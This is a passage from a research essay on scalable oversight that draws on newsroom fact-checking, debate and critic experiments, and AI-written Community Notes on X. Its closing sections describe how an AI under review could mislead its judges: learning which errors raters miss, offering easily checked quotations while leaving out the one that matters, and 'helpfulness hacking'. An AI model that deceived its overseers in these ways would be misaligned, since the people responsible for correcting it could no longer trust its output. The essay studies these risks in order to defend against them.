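These results look worse than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better with an unreliable chat assistant than they or the assistant did alone. Bowman and colleagues encouraged participants to cross-examine the assistant, for instance by asking it to criticise its own replies or by resetting the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim. The result seemed promising for oversight because it suggested that people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

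Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found little sign that questioning the model helped on the factual exam questions. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

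That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone detecting an error. Let k be the share of questions to which the person knows the answer, and m the model's accuracy. If what the person knows is unrelated to what the model knows, then

gain over the model alone = k × (1 − m)

Suppose the person knows 20% of the answers. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the pair scores 68%, eight points more than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain is only one point. In practice that gain would probably be even smaller, because the questions people can answer tend to be ones that a good model can answer too.

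The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern even if questioning the model helped. The pattern also didn't appear in Bowman and colleagues' other task, which asked about a long story. The instructions for that task advised participants to search the text for any passage the assistant quoted, so they could check the assistant without relying on their own knowledge. Recchia's first study fits the explanation, since its participants knew few of the answers and did not beat the model.

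### Arguments for both sides or one recommendation?

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model as the consultant. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) have since made a similar comparison in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, though they planted the errors themselves. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group had an assistant that recommended a single law and gave a short reason. Another had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several laws without choosing one. A third group had no assistant. Each person with an assistant received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

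| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The two-sided version helped greatly when the AI was wrong, especially when it favoured a law that was close to the right one. The 4.7-point loss when the AI was right could be chance. If it is real, the better choice depends on how often the AI is right. With p as that share, the two-sided version gives higher accuracy overall if

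28 × (1 − p) > 4.7 × p

which means that p must be below about 86%. Above that, a single recommendation would give more correct answers in total, although people would miss far more of the AI's errors. A developer who wants human judges mainly as a safeguard might still prefer the two-sided version.

The gain may also be smaller outside this experiment. In the two-sided version, the arguments for the wrong law were stronger than those for the other laws, but participants still saw the alternatives and had no preselected answer to overrule. An AI trained to persuade could argue much better for the wrong law.

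Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off in fact-checking. Showing people explanations for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it when that explanation was right. The simple debate that Jain and colleagues tested made no clear difference in either case.

### What AI critics find and miss

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in computer code, a job that OpenAI's paid reviewers already did. To get examples with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind the contractors preferred.

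CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, and included fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT by itself. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. This fits the pattern in newsrooms, where people find it easier to discard a bad suggestion than to notice a missing one.

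Newer critics still miss errors, especially omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, a large improvement on any single system. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from the paper. He did not measure how many false criticisms the systems made, and no human judge used their output.

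Finding a fault helps only if the judge recognises it as one, and experts don't always do so. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with only 44% of the errors the researchers had planted, and with 10% of the correct ratings.

Giving every reviewer the same critique can also make their judgments less independent. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial's ratings may be closer together only because all four people relied on the same critique.

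Users seem to like AI critics. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from a trial at the AAAI-26 conference. Respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These opinions don't show whether the reviews led to better decisions about which papers to accept.

### Who the judges were

Few of these studies used judges with relevant expertise, and those that did tested AI criticism or ratings instead of debate.

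| Study | Human judges or reviewers | AI tested |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly experienced debaters | GPT-4, alongside human debaters |
| McAleese and colleagues | Paid code reviewers | CriticGPT and ChatGPT |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 lay people | GPT-3.5 (the paper also names GPT-4) |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 freelancers, few with relevant experience | GPT-4 |
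| Rahman and colleagues | 68 lay people | GPT-4o |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 lay people | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 450 lay people | Advice with planted errors |
| *EduPanel* | Experts | AI ratings with planted errors |

Debate researchers deliberately use lay judges because they want to know what will happen when the AI knows much more than the person. But a professional fact-checker who knows little about surgery still knows how to trace a claim to its source and when to distrust a source. None of the debate studies tested people with that skill. Most of the models in these studies are also much weaker than those available in late 2026. Stronger models would probably argue better for both true and false answers, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

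The experiments with human judges also used models that had not been trained to win debates in front of those judges, so they provide little evidence on the other hope for debate, that training would make an AI more honest. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton's team in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

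### How an editor's challenge differs

An editor who challenges a draft looks for reasons it might be wrong, as an opposing debater does. But editors don't object to everything, so the fact that one objects is also evidence of a problem. If an editor who approves most drafts says that a source doesn't support the verdict, the writer has good reason to look again. A debater with an assigned side will object whether or not anything is wrong, so the judge can learn only from the quality of the objection. A critic that is free to report no faults is more like an editor, provided it doesn't invent faults.

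An editor can also decline to choose between "true" and "false". The magazine author's claim about vaccines was true on one reading and false on another. Two AIs told to argue opposite sides might each adopt the reading that supported their side, and both could make accurate statements without settling what the author meant. An editor could ask the writer to explain the choice of reading, call another expert or delay the article. Judges in most of these experiments had to choose one of two answers, even when they thought the evidence was too weak.

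Editors may also find what a draft leaves out, particularly if they repeat most of the research, as they do at Full Fact. An AI opponent could do the same if it searched for evidence itself. An opponent that sees only the draft, or is a copy of the model that wrote it, is more likely to miss the same things. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the same model argued both sides, so neither side could raise a fact that the model didn't know.

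## What the newsroom record predicts for AI-assisted oversight

The newsroom cases and the experiments support four predictions about AI-assisted oversight. Overseers will first adopt help that is easy to check. Assistants that give verdicts will make overseers more accurate on average but worse at catching the assistant's errors. Human review will become sparser as the volume of AI output grows. Overseers will also miss whatever the assistant doesn't show them.

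The table compares the evidence. Its last row covers a scheme on X in which AI writes short corrections to posts and volunteers vote on whether to show them.

| Case | What the tool supplied | Cost of checking it | Who adopted it | Errors that followed | Measured or reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squash | Earlier fact-checks of similar claims | Seconds | Nobody outside the lab that built it | Irrelevant matches, missed claims | Pop-ups counted, editors' choices not |
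| Full Fact AI | Claims worth checking | Seconds | Dozens of organisations | Missed claims, number unknown | Mostly reported |
| Verdict software | True-or-false labels | Close to a full fact-check | Very few fact-checkers | Wrong labels in tests | Mostly reported, one small experiment |
| Deepfake detectors | A score or label | Hours, sometimes impossible | Some journalists, often when other checks failed | Contradictory results, some over-reliance | Measured in a role-play with 24 people |
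| Generative AI | Research, translation, drafts | A minute to a full rereading | Just over half of surveyed organisations | Invented sources, misread evidence | Reported |
| DeepMind experiments | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts | Low, by web search | Paid raters | Fewer AI errors caught when raters saw reasoning and verdicts | Measured |
| Debate and critic experiments | Arguments, lists of faults | Varies by subject | Mostly paid participants | Confidence in wrong answers, missed omissions | Measured |
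| AI-written Community Notes | Short notes with links | Minutes | X | Unneeded notes, some false ones | Ratings measured, accuracy mostly not |

Newsrooms that adopted tools rarely measured how well their staff checked the output. Researchers who did measure this mostly studied paid participants, often for only a few hours. The predictions therefore combine evidence about what organisations adopt with evidence about how people judge in experiments. Community Notes comes closest to providing both, because X uses it every day and publishes the notes and ratings.

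### How AI-written Community Notes work

X, then called Twitter, began testing Community Notes in January 2021. Volunteers propose notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring method:

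predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average across all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. If only one political side likes a note, the match between f_u and f_n can account for those ratings, so i_n stays low. A note gets a high score only when people on both sides approve of it.

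Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed that AI should write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from inside the company. AI writers receive posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. A new writer has to pass automatic tests on 50 trial notes before raters see its work. Its daily quota then depends on how far its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones. A margin of 10% of its total notes allows 50 submissions a day, and a margin of 20% allows 500.

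X itself runs the largest AI writer. Two versions of Grok research each post and draft notes, and X trained one of them on what raters had previously found helpful. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. Another model withdraws notes whose early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. In four weeks of June 2026, the program drafted roughly 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which raters found about 3,600 helpful.

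AI's share of the visible Community Notes on X grew quickly. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified eight AI accounts that wrote 5–10% of them each day. Indicator put the AI share at about 23% earlier in 2026. X's own program wrote 52% in June and 55% in September, according to Miller and colleagues and DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. DiResta points out that it had not previously been clear that X ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. X had created Community Notes partly to avoid having to decide what was misinformation.

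Raters seem to like AI-written notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Some of the gap may arise because AI writers work only on posts that users have already questioned. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* makes a fairer comparison, between 1,614 notes by one AI writer and 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Fewer of the AI's notes reached helpful status (13.1% against 18.0%), but they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Based only on ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18).

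### What a helpfulness rating fails to measure

All these figures measure approval rather than accuracy. In the field test, raters who were less than fully satisfied called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%), but raters can report only the errors they notice.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, tried to check accuracy separately. They took human-written health notes that raters had found helpful and had AI models judge whether each was relevant, correct and helpful. Only 73% passed all three tests, and they concluded that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. The AI judges may have been wrong, and some notes may have failed only on relevance or helpfulness. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate. People wrote the notes in both studies, so neither figure shows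 how accurate AI-written notes are. X's team evaluates its own AI note writer by approval, speed and views, and reports no accuracy figure.

An unfavourable rating is just as hard to interpret. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined ratings of notes on posts that users had asked about. When people rejected a note that called a post misleading, they said that no note was needed in 54.3% of ratings and that the note was incorrect in only 29.4%. In the field test, raters called AI notes unneeded more often than human ones (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI had often treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim, so people clearly contributed judgement that it lacked.

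The rule that opposing sides must agree can also block accurate notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes viral claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims. Both people and AI wrote notes, but none were shown. But raters did stop some plain errors. CJR found an AI note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, and raters voted against showing it.

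### Help that is cheap to check will come first

Fact-checkers adopted claim detection and transcription while still refusing automated verdicts, which take much longer to check. If AI developers behave similarly, they will adopt assistants that quote the relevant clause of a contract or point to a suspicious line of code before they adopt one that classifies a whole contract as sound.

However, journalists mostly ignored the Duke lab's email alerts, even though the alerts took little effort to check. Deepfake detectors are the opposite exception, since some journalists who had run out of other options relied on scores they could hardly check. People who oversee very capable AI systems may often be in the same position.

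Who chooses the tool also matters. In a newsroom, the people who would have to check a tool's output often have a say in whether to use it, but an AI developer chooses the assistant and leaves the extra checking to raters. Similarly, X decided to let AI write notes, and its volunteers now rate AI notes that already contain a judgment, though they can still write their own. The prediction therefore has moderate support for professionals who choose their own tools, but weak support for AI companies, which may adopt whatever raises their measured scores.

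### Verdicts will raise average accuracy and weaken error detection

Newsrooms provide little evidence for this prediction, because fact-checkers mostly refused the verdicts. In Schmitt and colleagues' test, journalists did become less accurate on the two items the AI rated wrongly, but that finding rests on 54 judgments. The main support comes from experiments with lay people.

Let g be the accuracy that judges gain on items where the assistant is right, l the accuracy they lose where it is wrong, and p the share of items on which it is right. Seeing the assistant's output raises average accuracy if

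p × g > (1 − p) × l

For the DeepMind raters who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts, g was about 15 points and l about 16, so the break-even p was about 52%. The AI was right on 60.5% of the doubtful sentences, and the average rose slightly. If g and l stayed the same while the AI improved to 95%, the average would rise by about 13 points. Raters would still catch only about 45% of the AI's errors, compared with about 61% without help, but a developer who looked only at the average would see the assistant becoming steadily more useful.

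Both halves of the prediction have exceptions. Seeing verdicts lowered the DeepMind raters' average accuracy once they had more practice, and the law students who reviewed default judgments still caught most of their assistant's mistakes.

Still, several teams using different models and tasks have measured weaker error detection, so this is the best supported of the four predictions. The size of the drop seems to depend on how easily people can check the assistant's reasons. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced the harm in some experiments, but it may have made them do worse when the assistant was right.

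### Required review will thin as volume grows

Newsroom managers described tired reviewers and editors who could easily approve a text without opening its sources. These reports are plausible, but nobody measured how many errors the reviewers missed. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026) lists the effectiveness of human review among the subjects that still need research. Surveys can't measure that effectiveness. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 75% of the Americans who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time, but someone who checks one answer in 20 could truthfully say that too.

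In June 2026, X's program wrote 41% of the notes proposed on Community Notes, but those notes received 22% of the ratings. On average, each got about 40% as many ratings as other notes did. Much of this gap is deliberate, since the program withdraws notes that get poor early ratings, and Miller and colleagues count the difference as time saved for volunteers.

Other figures from X are less clear. DiResta reports in *Briefing* that 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings, but that this share has been fairly stable for three years. The shortage of raters therefore predates the AI writers. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimate that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend after Grok arrived. They projected that trend from only three months of data, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

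A shortage of people most affects the more demanding kinds of review. Since February 2026, X has also let volunteers suggest changes to some AI-drafted Community Notes, which the AI then revises. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. Yet the notes reached helpful status less often than those written by people or AI alone, and the researchers identify limited participation as a key reason.

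When reviewers can't keep up, the effect on quality depends on what happens to unreviewed items. On X, a note without enough ratings stays hidden, so a shortage of raters mainly means fewer corrections. A newsroom with a deadline, or a developer that accepts any output nobody has rejected, would let more errors through. Organisations can also limit how much there is to review, as X does with its quotas and as the Indian news site Scroll did for its editors. The prediction is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

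### Judges will miss what the assistant never surfaces

Squash's editors and the users of Full Fact's tools could not see what the software had missed, and neither organisation knew how much it missed. X's figures allow a rare estimate of such omissions, because volunteers also find misleading posts without the AI. The largest feed that X supplies to AI writers contained 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote helpful notes. X's program then predicts which posts in the feed are worth a note, and this step reduced the share to 55.8%, though some of the dropped posts would have had another chance in a smaller feed. Someone who rated only the AI's notes would have no reason to think about the missed posts.

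Automated tools can also miss evidence. DiResta's midterms bot often could not read state and local government websites, because many of them block automated visitors. It also could not read explanations of incidents that election officials posted on social media, though a person could. A rater who sees a note with two good links can't tell from the note that a better source exists.

Raters do catch some omissions. In the field test, "missing key points" appeared in about 38% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes, and about as often for human notes. Some of those raters presumably knew the subject already. AI also finds things that people overlook or at least don't get round to. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no proposed note from a human writer. An assistant can therefore reduce the total number of omissions even if its users can't see the ones it makes. A judge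 who sees only what the assistant has selected will almost certainly have this weakness, but its size is unknown in most settings because measuring it requires a separate search.

### Where newsrooms and AI oversight differ

Most of the differences between the two jobs suggest that oversight will be harder than newsroom experience implies.

Fact-checkers can usually get evidence that their software had no part in choosing, for example by calling a statistics office or the researcher behind a study. Someone judging an AI's plan for a new experiment may have no such source, which makes most kinds of help harder to check and should increase both over-reliance and missed omissions. However, overseers can run a system 50 times or reset it and ask again, which fact-checkers can't do with a politician. This repetition exposes random mistakes much better than consistent ones.

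Expertise also affects how often people follow wrong AI ratings. Journalists followed them less often than crowdworkers did. A judge who knows much less than the system will probably follow its wrong verdicts more often than either group.

Fact-checkers also publish every verdict under their organisation's name, and they can be sued over it. The fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with Community Notes, where outsiders don't know who the raters are or what standards they apply. The public doesn't know who an AI company's paid raters are either. Because overseers have less to lose from a mistake, they may accept automated verdicts sooner than fact-checkers did, and their review may become less thorough more quickly. Greater accountability might not help them catch many more errors, though, since the DeepMind raters still followed wrong verdicts when accurate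 work could earn them double pay.

Full Fact publishes about two fact-checks a day and can drop a claim it cannot settle. AI developers can also take samples, but if they leave out the cases that people find too hard, the system gets no useful feedback on them. Reviewers are therefore likely to be under more time pressure than fact-checkers in a newsroom.

When a fact-checker publishes a mistake, some readers will complain, and the publisher can correct it. Mistaken ratings in a training set have no readers to prompt complaints or corrections, so judges have fewer chances to learn when to distrust the assistant, and over-reliance could last longer. If an AI deletes files or transfers money because a judge wrongly approved it, a later correction may not undo the harm.

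The most important difference is that an AI system under review may be trying to mislead its judges. Politicians mislead people too, but the software that fact-checkers use has not helped them do it. An AI trained on human approval could learn which errors people tend to miss, and if the reviewer's assistant is a copy of the same model, it may miss them too. This would strengthen the predictions about error detection and omissions. It would also make quick checks less reassuring, because a deceptive system could supply accurate, easily confirmed quotations while leaving out the one that mattered.

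Li and colleagues foresaw a milder form of the problem on X, which they called "helpfulness hacking". An AI trained to win high ratings could become better at writing persuasive notes than accurate ones. X trains its main AI writer on past ratings. No published evidence shows that the writer has drifted in this way, but X's evaluation would not detect such a drift because it does not measure accuracy. Li and colleagues suggested having one AI attack each note and another defend it before people vote, and explicitly described this as scalable oversight.

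### Should people judge every item or audit a sample?

All four predictions assume that people will keep judging individual items. Once AI rates items more accurately than people do, human judgments may only add mistakes. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse, on average, than the AI alone.

Suppose an AI rates 10,000 items and gets 98% right, leaving 200 errors. Human reviewers catch half of those errors but also overturn 3% of the 9,800 correct ratings. They remove 100 errors and add 294, so the total almost doubles to 394. To avoid increasing the total, they could overturn at most about 1% of the correct ratings.

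On this view, people should decide what counts as a good answer and then audit random samples thoroughly. If experts check 300 random items and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below about 1%. They would need roughly the same number of checks whether the AI had rated 10,000 items or ten million, so auditing would relieve the pressure to rush reviews. Caulfield similarly forecasts that fact-checkers will supervise claims in batches.

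This argument is strong for routine work where experts can establish the right answers, but weaker for the tasks that motivated scalable oversight. Before the AI takes over the ratings, someone has to show that it rates better than people, and that requires a reliable answer key. Expert auditors have more time than ordinary raters, but they may be no better able to understand an advanced system's work. Random samples also tend to miss rare disasters. If one item in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one.

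Auditors who use AI to check AI also face the problem that two systems can make the same mistakes, as two deepfake detectors can, so their agreement can be weak evidence. In October 2025, an AI writer on X proposed a note saying that MSNBC's video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC both found that the video was from 2025. Raters never approved the note, but CJR reports that screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. According to *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*, Grok also told users that the video was old and cited the unapproved note, so its answer was not independent confirmation of the note.

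Two systems can also go wrong separately for the same reason. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes an AI-drafted note that confirmed a screenshot of the election results was genuine but did not address the real question, whether the screenshot showed anything suspicious. A second model that compared the note with its sources could easily have approved it. The drafting models in X's own program and at least one of the models that filter their work are versions of Grok, so they may share such weaknesses.

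People can help oversee an AI without being more accurate than it, as long as they make different mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were slightly less accurate overall than the AI but were often right where it was wrong. Letting people overrule the AI would lose much of that advantage, because they would also overturn many correct ratings. A developer could instead ask people to judge a random sample before they see the AI's answers, and have experts investigate the disagreements. The experts would need to do their own searches and review some of the material the AI had discarded.

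It may still be worth having a person review every irreversible action, even if that person is less accurate than the AI. The reviewer's mistakes matter less if the reviewer can only delay an action or refer it to someone else, because a needless delay usually does much less harm than approving a disastrous action.
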